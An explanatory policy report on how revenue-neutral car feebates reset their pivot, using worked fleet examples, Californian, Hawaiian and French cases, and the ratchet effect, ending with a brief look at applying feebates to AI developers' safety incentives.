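The table compares the rules using the invented fleet. One million people buy a car each year, the rate is €20 per g/km, and the average emissions of cars sold fall from 140 to 116 g/km over five years. For each g/km the pivot is above the average, the fund loses €20 million a year. The pivot starts at 140 g/km under every rule. Each cell gives the pivot for that year, with the deficit in brackets.

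| Year | Average sold | Pivot never moves | 5 g/km off every two years | Last year's average | Last year's average less the accumulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 140 (€0) | 140 (€0) | 140 (€0) | 140 (€0) |
| 2 | 134 | 140 (€120m) | 140 (€120m) | 140 (€120m) | 140 (€120m) |
| 3 | 128 | 140 (€240m) | 135 (€140m) | 134 (€120m) | 128 (€0) |
| 4 | 122 | 140 (€360m) | 135 (€260m) | 128 (€120m) | 122 (€0) |
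| 5 | 116 | 140 (€480m) | 130 (€280m) | 122 (€120m) | 116 (€0) |
| Total | | €1,200m | €800m | €480m | €120m |

### A schedule fixed in advance

Under a fixed schedule, the government publishes the pivot for every future year before the scheme begins and does not change it afterwards. To set the schedule, it needs only a guess at how fast cars will improve. France originally planned to lower its pivot by 5 g/km every two years.

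The schedule's main advantage is that buyers and carmakers know the pivot years ahead. But if the assumed rate of improvement is wrong, the rule doesn't correct it. The fleet here improves by 6 g/km a year and the schedule is based on 2.5, so the gap between the fleet and the pivot keeps widening. After five years, the fund has lost two-thirds of what it would have lost with a fixed pivot.

A guess can go out of date quickly. For their Californian study, Bunch and colleagues assumed that emission standards would tighten by 2 per cent a year from 2017. By the time they published it, the federal government and California's Air Resources Board had indicated 3 to 6 per cent. Suppose California had scheduled the pivot to fall by 2 per cent a year from the study's 2016 projection of 254 g/mi, and the average car had then followed the real standards. By 2025 the pivot would be 212 g/mi, while the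 average car would emit 193 g/mi if standards tightened by 3 per cent a year, or 146 g/mi if they tightened by 6 per cent. At $20 per g/mi, the scheme would be losing an average of about $370 to $1,300 per car sold.

### Last year's average

Under this rule an agency uses one year's sales-weighted average as the next year's pivot. It needs sales data but no forecast.

The pivot is always one year behind, so each year's gap is simply that year's improvement. Added together, the gaps equal the whole fall in the average since the scheme began, and the total deficit is

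rate × sales × (first average − latest average)

which here is €20 million × 24 = €480 million. The yearly deficit no longer grows, but the fund never gets its money back either. If cars stopped improving in year six, the fund would break even from year seven onwards and still owe €600 million, or €480 million if the improvement had stopped a year earlier.

German and Meszler point out that any yearly reset shrinks the rebates or raises the fees even on the many models that carry over unchanged from the year before. In this market, an unchanged car would cost its buyer €120 more each year, which a dealer might struggle to explain.

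### Paying back the debt

To recover the money, the agency converts the fund's debt into grams and subtracts it:

new pivot = last year's average − debt ÷ (rate × expected sales)

At the end of year two the fund owes €120 million, which is what setting the pivot 6 g/km lower would raise in a year. The agency therefore sets the pivot for year three at 134 − 6 = 128 g/km. It subtracted the 6 g/km to repay the debt, but the average car also improves by 6 g/km in year three, and the extra revenue only offsets that improvement. The fund breaks even and still owes €120 million. The same happens every year afterwards.

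This is a good result, because with steady sales the debt at the end of any year equals only the cost of that year's improvement, however long the scheme has been running. If the average stays at 116 g/km in year six, the pivot falls to 110 and the fund clears the whole debt in a year.

The formula needs a sales forecast, which matters in a recession because lower sales reduce the amount recovered. If sales fell from 1,000,000 to 800,000, a pivot 6 grams below the average would recover €96 million instead of €120 million.

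An agency can also repay only part of the debt each year. With steady improvement, the debt then settles at

cost of one year's improvement ÷ share repaid each year

Repaying half leaves a lasting debt of €240 million. Repaying nothing is the same as using last year's average as the pivot, and the debt grows for as long as cars improve.

### What happens in a bad year

Repaying everything at once looks like the obvious choice only if cars improve by the same amount each year, and they don't. Suppose fuel prices jump in year three and drop back in year four, so that the average goes 140, 134, 118, 126, 116, ending at the same figure as it would with steady improvement.

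| Rule | Debt after five steady years | Debt after the fuel price jump | Largest change in the pivot in one year, with the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot never moves | €1,200m | €1,320m | 0 |
| 5 g/km off every two years | €800m | €920m | 5 g/km |
| Last year's average | €480m | €480m | 16 g/km |
| Last year's average less half the debt | €225m | €215m | 22.5 g/km |
| Last year's average less the whole debt | €120m | €200m | 32 g/km |

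With full repayment, the pivot drops from 128 to 102 g/km in year four, just as buyers are going back to larger cars. The fund takes in €480 million that year and ends up with a surplus, so the pivot rises to 134 in year five. The 32-gram rise is worth €640 on every car, so anyone who waited a few weeks to buy in the new year would save that much.

Half repayment leaves almost the same debt after the fuel price jump and makes the largest change about a third smaller, but it requires a somewhat larger loan in quiet years. It is probably the better rule in a real market, where nobody can predict the average to within a few grams.

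A government may also want a one-way rule, which lets the pivot tighten but never loosen. Combined with full repayment, this rule would hold the pivot at 102 in year five. The fund would then have €440 million it didn't need, collected because petrol was expensive two years earlier. One-way rules therefore work better with a cap on how far the pivot can fall in a year.

### Old data

The table assumes that the agency knows last year's average and debt on January 1. But an agency that has to publish next year's pivot in October has complete figures only for the previous calendar year. If it uses those in the full repayment formula, the average and the debt are both two years old when the new pivot takes effect.

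| Year | Average sold | Pivot | Balance for the year | Debt at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 140 | €0 | €0 |
| 2 | 134 | 140 | −€120m | €120m |
| 3 | 128 | 140 | −€240m | €360m |
| 4 | 122 | 128 | −€120m | €480m |
| 5 | 116 | 110 | +€120m | €360m |
| 6 | 110 | 98 | +€240m | €120m |
| 7 | 104 | 98 | +€120m | €0 |
| 8 | 98 | 104 | −€120m | €120m |

The cycle starts again from year eight and never dies down. The fleet improves by exactly 6 g/km every year, so the swings come entirely from the delay, which leads the agency to keep charging buyers for a debt they have already partly repaid.

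The best remedy is more recent data. Car registrations are available monthly, so in October the agency can estimate the current year's average and debt from nine months of sales. Repaying half the debt each year also dampens the cycle, but if the agency still uses the older data, the fund settles at a debt of about €480 million.

### Forecasting the average

All the rules based on past averages are late by design, and a forecast can make up for that. German and Meszler recommend setting each new pivot from two things: the money the fund has banked or borrowed, and the improvement expected in the next period. They suggest estimating the improvement from past rates or from the rate that emission standards require. As a formula:

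new pivot = last year's average − expected improvement − debt ÷ (rate × expected sales)

If the agency correctly expects average emissions to fall by 6 g/km a year, the fund never goes into debt. If it expects a fall of only 4 g/km, the pivot in year two is 136, the average is 134 and the fund loses €40 million. In year three the pivot is 134 − 4 − 2 = 128, which equals the average, and the debt stays at €40 million from then on. Without the repayment term, the fund would lose another €40 million every year, and the debt would reach €160 million by the end of year five.

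Under this rule, the debt is only as large as the latest forecasting error. Even a crude forecast helps if it is more accurate than assuming no improvement. But forecasts based on past rates can be far off. In France, average emissions had been falling by 1 or 2 g/km a year before the bonus-malus, then fell by 9 g/km in its first year. The rule would have left a debt equivalent to 7 or 8 g/km, but it would have started to recover the money in 2009, a year before France first lowered its thresholds.

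A forecast is also open to dispute. A finance ministry that dislikes deficits will want it to assume fast improvement, and a carmaker with large cars to sell will want it to assume slow improvement. An average of last year's sales leaves much less room for dispute.

### A trigger

Under a trigger rule, the agency checks once a year how far the scheme is out of balance and resets the pivot only if the imbalance exceeds a limit.

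Suppose the agency must reset the pivot to the latest yearly average whenever the gap between them exceeds 10 g/km. The gap is 6 grams in year two and 12 in year three, so the agency resets the pivot to 128 for year four. The average that year is already 122, and by year five the gap is 12 again. Losses total €720 million, only slightly less than under the fixed schedule. With a limit of 5 grams, the agency would have to reset the pivot every year from the end of year two, and the result would be the same as using last year's average.

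A limit on the yearly gap can also let losses continue indefinitely. If the average stops 9 grams below the pivot, the fund loses €180 million every year and the agency never has to act. Limiting the fund's total debt instead would eventually force a reset. Suppose the agency resets the pivot once the debt exceeds €200 million, and sets it low enough to repay what the fund owes. The fund owes €360 million after year three, so the pivot falls from 140 to 110 grams. The fund has repaid everything by the end of year five. But the reset adds €600 to the cost of every car overnight, after three years in which the pivot didn't change.

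Triggers suit a scheme whose average mostly fluctuates around a steady level and only occasionally drifts. New cars improve nearly every year, so in a car feebate a trigger mainly delays a predictable reset.

### Scaling the rebates to the fees

A government can leave the pivot alone and adjust the rebates instead. At the end of the year, it divides the fees it collected by the rebates buyers claimed, and pays that fraction of each claim. This way the fund can't run a deficit, and the government doesn't have to forecast anything.

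In the three-car example, where the scheme collected €200 million and owed €320 million, each €800 rebate would shrink to €500. The price gap between the cleanest and dirtiest car would fall from €1,600 to €1,300. That is tolerable for a year, but the cuts get worse as the fleet improves, because claims rise while fees fall. In the ten-year simulation with a fixed pivot, fees covered 43 per cent of rebates by 2018, 15 per cent by 2021 and 4 per cent by 2024. If the government had scaled the rebates using those totals, a nominal $1,000 rebate would have been worth $43 at the end. (Smaller rebates would have attracted fewer buyers, so the real figure would be somewhat higher.)

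Raising the fees instead would be even less realistic. In 2024 they would have had to be 23 times as large.

Scaling also means buyers don't learn the size of the rebate until after the year ends, and an unknown rebate is a weak reason to choose one car over another. The government could announce the fraction in advance, based on last year's fees, but then total rebates could again exceed the fees collected. Scaling is useful as an emergency measure, alongside a rule that moves the pivot.

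### Reserves, loans and early surpluses

Every rule except scaling can leave the fund short of cash, and buyers expect their rebates whether or not the fees have come in. German and Meszler suggest either a loan that lasts until the next reset or a small surplus saved for later years.

A loan is cheap under a good reset rule, provided the lender knows that the next reset will happen. At 4 per cent interest, a standing debt of €120 million costs €4.8 million a year, which the agency can cover by lowering the pivot by a quarter of a gram.

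A reserve costs buyers a little at the start. In the three-car example, the neutral pivot was 134.3 g/km, and fees and rebates each came to about €274 million. Building a reserve equal to 15 per cent of the rebates in the first year would mean lowering the pivot by about 2 g/km, or charging every buyer roughly €39 more. Once the reserve is full, the pivot can return to its neutral level.

If the government rarely resets the pivot, German and Meszler advise setting it so that the scheme collects net fees in the early years and spends them later, when more cars earn rebates. For the invented fleet, the pivot that balances over five years is 128, the average of the five yearly averages. The fund runs a surplus of €240 million in year one and €120 million in year two, breaks even in year three, and pays out the accumulated €360 million in years four and five.

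A government may find it hard to leave that much money untouched through an election. Resetting every two years, with pivots of 137 and then 125 g/km, would require savings of only €60 million. The amount needed rises roughly with the square of the time between resets, which is a good argument for resetting often. The early surplus also depends on a forecast that the average will fall by 6 g/km a year. If it fell by 8 instead, the fund would use up its savings and finish €400 million in debt.

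### DRIVE+ and AB 493

California's legislature debated these questions for almost two decades without adopting a feebate. State Senator Gary Hart introduced the first of the two best-known plans, "Demand-Based Reductions in Vehicle Emissions Plus Reductions in Carbon Dioxide" (DRIVE+), in 1990. According to Bunch and colleagues, dealers would have sent the fees to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which would have paid rebates to buyers. A special fund would have held the money, with a reserve account to keep the scheme revenue-neutral when sales fluctuated. One version included the sale of a special licence plate to help pay the start-up costs.

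The bill, SB 1905, passed easily, but Governor George Deukmejian vetoed it. Hart tried again in 1991, 1992 and 1993, and each time the bill failed in the legislature.

DRIVE+ charged for smog as well as CO2, which would have made resets more complicated. The 1993 version started with these values:

| Pollutant | Value per g/mi |
|---|---|
| Oxides of nitrogen | $2,200 |
| Hydrocarbons | $1,925 |
| Particulates | $586 |
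| Carbon monoxide | $220 |
| Carbon dioxide | $2.50 |

If these values work as straight-line rates, the scheme still needs only one pivot. Each car's total is the sum of its emissions, each multiplied by its value, and the neutral pivot is the sales-weighted average of those totals. But the pivot can move for five reasons. A fall of 0.1 g/mi in average hydrocarbon emissions would cost the fund $192.50 per car, as much as a fall of 77 g/mi in CO2. A stricter smog standard could therefore have emptied the reserve even if cars' fuel use had not changed.

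Assemblyman Ira Ruskin's bill, AB 493, dealt only with greenhouse gases. Autoblog's *laws can help to cut down pollution by making consumers happy* (2007) describes a self-financing programme with a zero band that covered 20 to 25 per cent of cars and trucks and had to include all vehicle types. Brown (2007) reported that payments would run from $100 to $2,500, in a trade magazine column that objected to penalising companies for buying the right work vehicle. The Los Angeles Times (2008) listed Hummers, Dodge Vipers and Chevy Tahoes among the cars that would carry a fee, and the Toyota Prius and Honda Civic among those due a rebate.

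The cap would have made resets less effective. At $20 per g/mi, a car reaches the $2,500 limit when it is 125 g/mi from the pivot. Beyond that, a small change in the pivot doesn't affect its payment. If a fifth of the cars sold were at one of the two limits, the agency would have to lower the pivot by 1.25 grams to raise as much money as a one-gram reduction would raise without the cap. Bunch and colleagues add that a surcharge could not exceed the sales tax on the car, so the limit on surcharges would have been lower for cheap models.

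The bill split the work among the Air Resources Board, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Board of Equalization, a tax agency. Automotive Fleet (2008) reported that the air board would have ranked the vehicles while the tax agency managed the fund. A reset needs information from both, and Canada's scheme had already shown how awkward such a division can be. The setup cost was a much smaller problem, since the two boards needed a total of about $2.35 million before the first fee arrived, equivalent to less than a tenth of a gram on the pivot in a market of 1.5 million cars.

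AB 493 failed in the Assembly on 6 June 2007 with a tied vote of 35 to 35, according to Open States' record of the bill, *AB 493*. Supporters brought it back in January 2008, and it died on 4 February without another recorded vote.

### A reset clause in detail

The Hawaii Legislature's bill *Relating to Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2008) gives a better idea of how a legislature might write the reset into law. It has the same zero band and payment limits as AB 493. It sets the pivot at the average emissions of all vehicles of the same model year and has the state's business department multiply each car's distance from that average by a dollar value.

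The department would adjust the schedule and the zero band every year, using recent sales and expected changes. It could wait two years only if the programme was in no danger of a deficit and waiting served the programme's goals. Within a model year it could make one further correction, starting on the first day of a month at least 90 days after the decision. The fees would have to cover rebates, refunds, running costs and a reserve of about 15 per cent of expected rebates. The department could change the reserve if it proved too large or too small.

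This combines a forecast, a yearly reset, an emergency correction and a reserve, all described above. It would probably have worked well in France. The French finance ministry expected a large deficit by June 2008. Under the Hawaiian clause, a decision by the end of that month could have taken effect on 1 October, but the French government did not change the thresholds until January 2010. The reserve alone would not have been enough, since fifteen per cent of the €483 million France budgeted for rebates is €72 million, a third of the first year's deficit.

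The fund could also build up cash before it paid anything out, because the department could start the rebates up to 60 days after the fees. Sixty days is about 16 per cent of a year, so if people bought cars evenly through the year, those early fees would cover the whole reserve. Purchases wouldn't be even, since anyone planning to buy a clean car would wait for the rebate, but the fund would still hold the first weeks' fees. For start-up costs, the bill allowed a loan from the state's clean air fund, which the programme had to repay with interest within its first year.

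The department had to place the zero band so that buyers could still choose among several types of vehicle, including light trucks, without paying a fee. This clause could have limited how far the band could fall. If cars improved faster than trucks, a band that followed the average would fall too low to include trucks. The department would then have to keep the band higher than revenue neutrality required and make up the revenue another way, for example by charging more per gram.

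Ruskin's next attempt went in the opposite direction. California Legislature's *AB 1212* (2009), as he introduced it, contained no reset clause and left almost the whole design to the Air Resources Board. The board could start a feebate if it judged one useful for the state's climate goals, and had to start one if California's emission standards for cars fell through or met long delays. The programme had to be self-financing "to the extent possible". (The findings in another Hawaii Legislature bill from 2008 are almost word for word the same as those in AB 1212, so the two states' drafters probably shared material.)

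The bills also differed on who could release the money. Hawaii's bill allowed spending from the fund without a new vote each year. Under AB 1212, the board could spend the fees only after the legislature appropriated them, so a late budget could have delayed rebates even if the fund had enough cash. AB 1212 also required the board to keep the charge from counting as a tax under California's constitution by tying it to the burdens that high-emission cars impose and to the programme's costs. This requirement would probably have made a large early surplus hard to defend in court.

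### Neutral pivots in the Californian model

Bunch and colleagues used a model to choose a neutral pivot for each year from 2011 to 2025. They could test a pivot against the model's simulated sales and try again, but a government gets only one attempt a year. Their results therefore show what a feebate could do if the resets worked perfectly. They list neutrality under uncertain economic conditions among the main design problems, and they think a feebate needs a procedure for adjusting fees and rebates even if it doesn't have to be neutral.

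With a footprint-based pivot and a rate of $20 per g/mi, the average fee is $700 and the average rebate is $600, the smallest payments of any design in the study. The single pivot has the largest payments and saves the most CO2. It also takes the most away from car buyers, but it brings the largest net benefit to society when fuel savings are counted over a car's whole life.

The results change a good deal if other states join. At the time, thirteen states had signalled that they would adopt California's emission standards. Together with California, they made up 35 to 40 per cent of the American market.

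| Area covered (footprint-based pivot) | Average fee | Average rebate | Cut in California's average new-car emissions, 2011–2025 | CO2-equivalent saved in California in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California only | $700 | $600 | 9 g/mi (3%) | 3 million tonnes |
| California and 13 states | $675 | $550 | 12 g/mi (5%) | 5 million tonnes |
| Whole United States | $600 | $500 | 24 g/mi (10%) | 9 million tonnes |

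California's neutral pivot depends partly on decisions made outside the state, because emissions fall further in a larger market, even though the payments are smaller. If California had planned its pivots for a scheme of its own and Congress had then adopted a national one while California kept its own fund, the average car sold in the state would have emitted 15 g/mi less than planned. At $20 per g/mi, the fund would have lost $300 a car, or $450 million a year on sales of 1.5 million cars. Unlike a fixed schedule, a rule that subtracts the accumulated debt would recover this money without anyone having to predict what Congress would do.

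### California's rebate plan for 2026

The electric-car rebate in Governor Gavin Newsom's January 2026 budget proposal has no pivot to reset, because it draws on the state budget. *Newsom administration weighs size of EV rebate* (Nieves, 2026) reports that state officials told lawmakers in March that each rebate could be worth between $1,500 and $7,500 and that there could be between 52,000 and 260,000 of them. The smallest rebate times the largest number is $390 million, as is the largest rebate times the smallest number, so the total is evidently fixed and the officials were deciding how many rebates to divide it into.

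By May the Air Resources Board was leaning towards a $3,500 incentive, half of it from the state, and hoped to launch the programme on 1 July, according to *California officials targeting $3,500 incentive for new EV rebate* (Nieves, 2026). Carmakers would presumably pay the rest, since a draft bill published by the California Department of Finance (2026) requires participating manufacturers to tell buyers that part of the incentive comes from the state. The draft would end the programme in September 2031.

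A budget of $390 million pays for about 111,000 rebates of $3,500 each. Fixing the budget protects the treasury as reliably as scaling the rebates does, but anyone who applies after the money runs out gets no rebate. To raise its half of the cost from fees instead, California would have to charge the buyers of 1.5 million other cars about $130 each.

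## Does a pivot that keeps moving weaken the incentive to improve?

Bunch and colleagues worried that the frequent resets needed to balance a feebate would leave buyers and carmakers unsure what to expect. German and Meszler are less concerned, because a government can keep the rate constant for many years while the pivot moves. They call this constant signal perhaps the greatest advantage of feebates over emission standards. Governments rarely set standards more than about eight years ahead, and they tend to relax or delay longer-term ones. The United States required cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985, lowered the figure to 26 in 1986 and didn't return to 27.5 until 1990.

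The argument works well if the pivot would fall by the same amount whatever any one carmaker did, but less well if a carmaker's own improvements lower it.

### What a carmaker has to forecast

Suppose a carmaker can cut a model from 120 to 110 g/km at its next redesign. Bunch and colleagues assume that redesigns typically come every five years, so the company will sell the redesigned car for about that long. The rate is €20 per g/km, and the pivot falls from 140 to 116 g/km over the five years, as it would if it tracked the invented fleet exactly.

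Cutting the model's emissions from 120 to 110 g/km is worth €200 per car in every year, however fast the pivot falls. At 110 g/km, its rebate shrinks from €600 in the first year to €120 in the fifth. At 120 g/km, it would have earned a rebate of €400 in the first year and paid a fee of €80 in the fifth.

The carmaker does need to forecast the pivot to predict its total sales. If the pivot fell by 10 g/km a year instead of 6, the average rebate on the 110 g/km model would be €200 instead of €360. The €160 difference is 0.7 per cent of the price of a €24,000 car, and would reduce sales by about a third of 1 per cent under the assumption Ramji and colleagues make about car buyers. Rival models would also cost €160 more, so the model would keep its position in the market.

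A step schedule makes the forecast much more important. In 2009, a French buyer of a car emitting 119 g/km received €700. The 2010 reset cut that to €100, and the 2011 reset cut it to nothing. Over those two years, the middle of the zero band fell by about 15 g/km. On a straight-line schedule at €20 per g/km, that would have cost the buyer €300. Instead, a company that had designed its car to emit just under 120 g/km saw the rebate fall by €700, €600 of it in January 2010.

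A stepped schedule can also weaken the incentive, even when the pivot doesn't move. D'Haultfœuille, Givord and Boutin (2013), in *The Environmental Effect of Green Taxation*, used monthly registrations to study the first year of the French scheme, before any reset. Among private cars, the share qualifying for the €700 rebate rose from about 20 per cent to nearly 50 per cent, but average emissions fell only 5 per cent below their earlier trend, because many buyers had chosen a car at 120 g/km over one at 121 or 122.

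German and Meszler's argument also depends on a constant rate, which France did not maintain. From 2008 to 2010, the scheme made a car at 90 g/km €1,000 cheaper relative to one at 135 g/km. That advantage fell to €800 in 2011 and €400 in 2012, because the government cut the rebates as well as the thresholds. The Institute of Transportation Studies brief on a Californian feebate proposes adjusting "the rates" every year as fuel economy changes. If this means changing the charge per gram, carmakers would lose the certainty that German and Meszler value.

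Carmakers also have to guess whether the scheme will survive. If they expect a one in five chance each year that the government will abolish it, then over five years the expected reward for each gram they remove falls from €100 per car to €67. Bunch and colleagues interviewed carmakers with about 72 per cent of the American market. Two said Canada's scheme was too short-lived and had produced a lot of gaming and little new technology, while another said it had motivated the company to improve a model so that it would qualify. If deficits make abolition more likely, regular resets may protect the incentive more than they weaken it.

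### The ratchet effect

The pivot in these examples moved independently of the carmaker. If a carmaker's own improvement makes its future benchmark stricter, it has less incentive to improve. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The classic example is a factory manager in a planned economy who beats the production target, gets a higher target the next year, and learns not to beat targets by much.

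Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a manager who earns a bonus for every unit above the target. Each year the planner raises the target by a fixed fraction of the previous year's excess. The share of the original incentive that survives is

interest rate ÷ (interest rate + fraction)

At 5 per cent interest, a planner who raises the target each year by the whole excess leaves the manager with about 5 per cent of the incentive. Raising it by only a tenth of the excess leaves a third. Even a slow ratchet weakens the incentive a lot, because the target keeps rising until it catches up with what the manager can do.

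Weitzman's manager knows the rule in advance. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) considers a planner who has no fixed rule. This planner learns how productive a factory is from its output, then writes a new incentive scheme. Because the planner can't credibly promise to ignore what the output reveals, a productive factory has a reason to look unproductive. France was closer to this case than to Weitzman's, because its government tightened the schedule three times in three years, after seeing how far carmakers and buyers had adapted.

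### How much of the reward survives

How much a moving pivot weakens the incentive to improve depends on whose results are used to set it. Suppose a carmaker permanently cuts the emissions of all its cars by 1 g/km, and sales don't change. At a rate of €20 per g/km, the cut is worth €20 per car in the first year under any rule that sets the pivot from past results.

If the pivot is the carmaker's own emissions level from the year before, a cut of 1 g/km in year one lowers the pivot by 1 g/km in year two, so the carmaker is rewarded for the cut for only one year.

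If the pivot is last year's average over all carmakers, it falls only by the carmaker's share of sales. With a share of 10 per cent, the pivot falls by 0.1 g/km, and the carmaker keeps €18 per car in each later year. With 40 per cent, it keeps €12. In general,

gain in each later year = rate × (1 − share of sales)

If the agency leaves the carmaker's own results out of the average, the improvement never affects its pivot and the carmaker keeps the full €20.

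| Pivot | Year 1 | Year 2 | Each later year | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's own level last year | €20 | €0 | €0 | €20 |
| Last year's average, maker with 10% | €20 | €18 | €18 | €92 |
| Last year's average, maker with 40% | €20 | €12 | €12 | €68 |
| Same, with full debt repayment, 10% | €20 | €16 | €18 | €90 |
| Same, with full debt repayment, 40% | €20 | €4 | €12 | €60 |
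| Average of the other makers | €20 | €20 | €20 | €100 |

Debt repayment strengthens the effect in year two, because the agency lowers the pivot to the new average and also recovers what the improvement cost the fund in year one. This leaves the dominant maker with €4 of the €20.

The same percentages apply when a company improves only one model. Improving a model with few sales barely moves the average, but the lower pivot applies to every car the company sells, so the loss per improved car is still the rate times the company's total market share.

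A pivot set at the average over all carmakers weakens the incentive to improve far less than Weitzman's slow ratchet does. When a carmaker with a 10 per cent share improves, the pivot falls by a tenth of the improvement and stops there, whereas Weitzman's target keeps rising. The effect should therefore be modest in most car markets. In Bunch and colleagues' projection without a feebate, several competing companies shared the roughly 39 per cent of Californian car revenue that went to Asian mass-market brands. But if such companies agreed to hold back improvements, their combined share would determine how much they saved.

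Separate pivots for vehicle classes can make the effect much larger. If a company with a tenth of the whole market sells half of all vans, a pivot based on average van emissions would reduce its later reward for improving them by half. California's DRIVE+ bill originally had six vehicle classes. The 1992 version merged them into one, which would have simplified the scheme and weakened the ratchet effect.

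Bunch and colleagues' model can't measure any of this. It assumes a competitive market and sets car designs for 2011 to 2025 together, so carmakers in effect know the later standards. Bunch and colleagues acknowledge that perfect foresight can lead a model to overestimate improvements, which is partly why they modelled the years before 2011 separately.

### Leaving a carmaker out of its own average

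Giving each carmaker a pivot based only on its competitors restores the full incentive, but fees and rebates may no longer balance. To see why, let A be the market average, e the carmaker's own average and s its share of sales. For simplicity, all figures are from the same year.

average of the other makers = (A − s × e) ÷ (1 − s)

Subtracting this from e gives the distance on which the carmaker's customers pay:

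e − average of the other makers = (e − A) ÷ (1 − s)

When the pivot is the sales-weighted average, A, the carmakers' distances from it, weighted by sales, add up to zero. Leaving a carmaker out of its own average divides its distance by 1 − s, where s is its share of sales. If every carmaker has the same share, all the distances grow by the same proportion and still cancel. If the shares differ, the distances of large carmakers grow more than those of small ones, so the total may no longer be zero.

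Suppose one carmaker has 40 per cent of a million sales and averages 125 g/km, while six others have 10 per cent each and average 150 g/km. The market average is 140 g/km.

| | Dominant maker | Each small maker |
|---|---|---|
| Average emissions | 125 g/km | 150 g/km |
| Average of the other makers | 150 g/km | 138.9 g/km |
| Average payment per car | rebate of €500 | fee of €222 |
| Cars sold by all makers of this kind | 400,000 | 600,000 |
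| Total | €200m paid out | €133m collected |

The fund loses €67 million a year. If the dominant maker's cars emitted 155 g/km and the other makers' cars emitted 130, the fund would have a surplus of the same size.

The agency could close the gap by adding €67 to the price of every car, but this charge would also depend on the results. If the dominant maker cut its emissions by another 1 g/km, its buyers would receive €8 million more and the small makers' buyers would pay €5.3 million more. To cover the difference, the charge would have to rise by about €2.70 per car. The dominant maker would then keep roughly €17.30 of its €20, still much more than the €12 it would keep under an ordinary average.

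The main drawback is that identical cars no longer carry the same payment. A 140 g/km car from the dominant maker earns €200, while the same car from a small maker carries a fee of €22. The difference is unrelated to emissions and favours the dominant maker. Recovering the last €8 of a €100 reward for a carmaker with a tenth of the market hardly justifies this unequal treatment.

### Buyers who hurry or wait

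If the pivot falls by 6 g/km on 1 January, anyone planning to buy a car that month can save €120 by buying in December. If it rises, December buyers have a reason to wait. The saving matters more to someone buying a cheap car, and cheap cars are often small, so the December rush would probably make the old year's average emissions slightly too low. An agency that used this average would set the next pivot slightly too low.

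The direct cost to the fund is small. A market of one million cars a year sells about 83,000 a month. If half of January's buyers bought in December instead to avoid the 6 g/km reset, the fund would lose €5 million. With a reset of 30 g/km, like the one in the trigger example, the same shift would cost €25 million.

The best-measured case is the start of the French scheme. The government announced it on 25 October 2007, with rebates for cars ordered from 5 December and fees on cars first registered from 1 January. D'Haultfœuille and colleagues found that registrations spiked in December, especially for the most polluting cars, then dipped in January and dipped less in February. They saw no noticeable change in November, probably because of the delay between ordering a car and registering it. Zemo's *French Government declares car 'feebates' system a success* (2008) also reported a surge in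 purchases of 4x4s before the fees began.

The disturbance lasted about three months. D'Haultfœuille and colleagues excluded it from their measurement of the 13 per cent rise in sales by comparing September to November 2007 with March to May 2008. They attribute the rise largely to overly generous rebates, so the level of the payments affected sales for much longer than the rush to avoid them did.

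They put the scheme's cost to the state in 2008 at €285 million, close to the €290 million implied by that year's sales. With the 2007 mix of cars, a month's fees would have been about €40 million, so even if the rush had cost the state a full month of fees, it would have explained only about a seventh of the deficit.

A launch should also cause a bigger rush than a typical reset. In France, a buyer could save up to €2,600 by registering a car before the fees began, while a 5 g/km reset on a straight-line schedule at €20 per g/km is worth €100. A reset can be worth much more under a step schedule. When France tightened its thresholds in January 2010, the buyer of the 119 g/km car could have saved €600 by ordering a few weeks earlier.

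### Notice, formulas, limits and schedules

Carmakers need notice of a pivot change so they can redesign their cars, but notice also gives buyers time to rush their purchases. D'Haultfœuille and colleagues note that certifying a modified car typically takes several months, and cite evidence that new technology appeared about two years after the first oil shock. The 90 days' notice in Hawaii's 2008 bill would have been too short for a carmaker to redesign anything, but long enough for many buyers to buy before the change. Charging fees by registration date, as France did, limits the rush to cars that dealers can deliver in time.

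A published formula lets carmakers estimate the pivot several years ahead from sales data and emission standards, so they don't have to guess what a minister will decide. It doesn't show buyers exactly when to buy. The ratchet effect remains, because a dominant company can use the formula to calculate exactly what its improvements will cost it later. But the formula prevents the problem in Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole's model, in which the planner uses each improvement as a reason to write a tougher scheme.

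More frequent resets can reduce the rush. An agency that lowers the pivot by 0.5 g/km every month raises the price of a car by €10 each time, instead of €120 every January. Few people would buy a car a month early to save €10. Monthly changes would be a nuisance for dealers, and the agency would have to fix each buyer's pivot at the order date so that a late delivery didn't change the price.

Limiting the pivot's yearly change protects buyers from large jumps but can leave the fund deeper in debt. In the earlier example of a sudden rise in fuel prices, full debt repayment moved the pivot by as much as 32 g/km in a year, or €640 per car. A limit of 8 g/km would keep each change to at most €160 per car, but the fund would end the five years owing €360 million instead of €200 million. The limit also has to be larger than the fleet's usual yearly improvement, or the debt will keep growing.

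A multi-year schedule gives carmakers the most certainty. Suppose the agency publishes five pivots at a time and bases the next five on the final year's average, with no debt repayment. An improvement made early in the period then earns the full reward for up to five years. But a large company with an improvement ready in the final year may prefer to hold it back.

| Share of sales | Release in the final year | Wait until the next period |
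|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 + 5 × €18 = €110 | 5 × €20 = €100 |
| 40% | €20 + 5 × €12 = €80 | 5 × €20 = €100 |

The totals cover the final year and the five years after it. Waiting is profitable for any company with more than 20 per cent of sales, but it never is with yearly resets. The agency can remove the reason to wait by basing the pivot on the average of all five years, so that the final year counts for only a fifth. The dominant company would then earn €112 per car by releasing the improvement at once. But a five-year average is out of date. In the invented fleet it is 128 g/km when the latest cars average 116, so the agency would have to subtract an expected improvement and recover the money through a correction clause if its forecast was wrong.

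## How would a moving safety benchmark for AI developers be set?

Nobody appears to have published a feebate design for AI developers, so a new one has to borrow from the car schemes. Several proposals contain one part of a feebate.

The closest proposal to a feebate for AI developers is in Trout (2024), *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Developers would have to buy indemnity from the government against disasters that private insurers won't cover. The government would survey experts, including the developers, about each developer's risk and set that developer's fee accordingly. Trout recommends using the fees to help fund safety research. A safer developer would pay less but would never receive a rebate, as it could under a feebate.

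*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical model of companies that supply and adopt language models, treats fines and subsidies as separate tools. Fines increase safety investment without outside funding, but they reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but the regulator has to fund them. A feebate would use the fines to pay for the subsidies.

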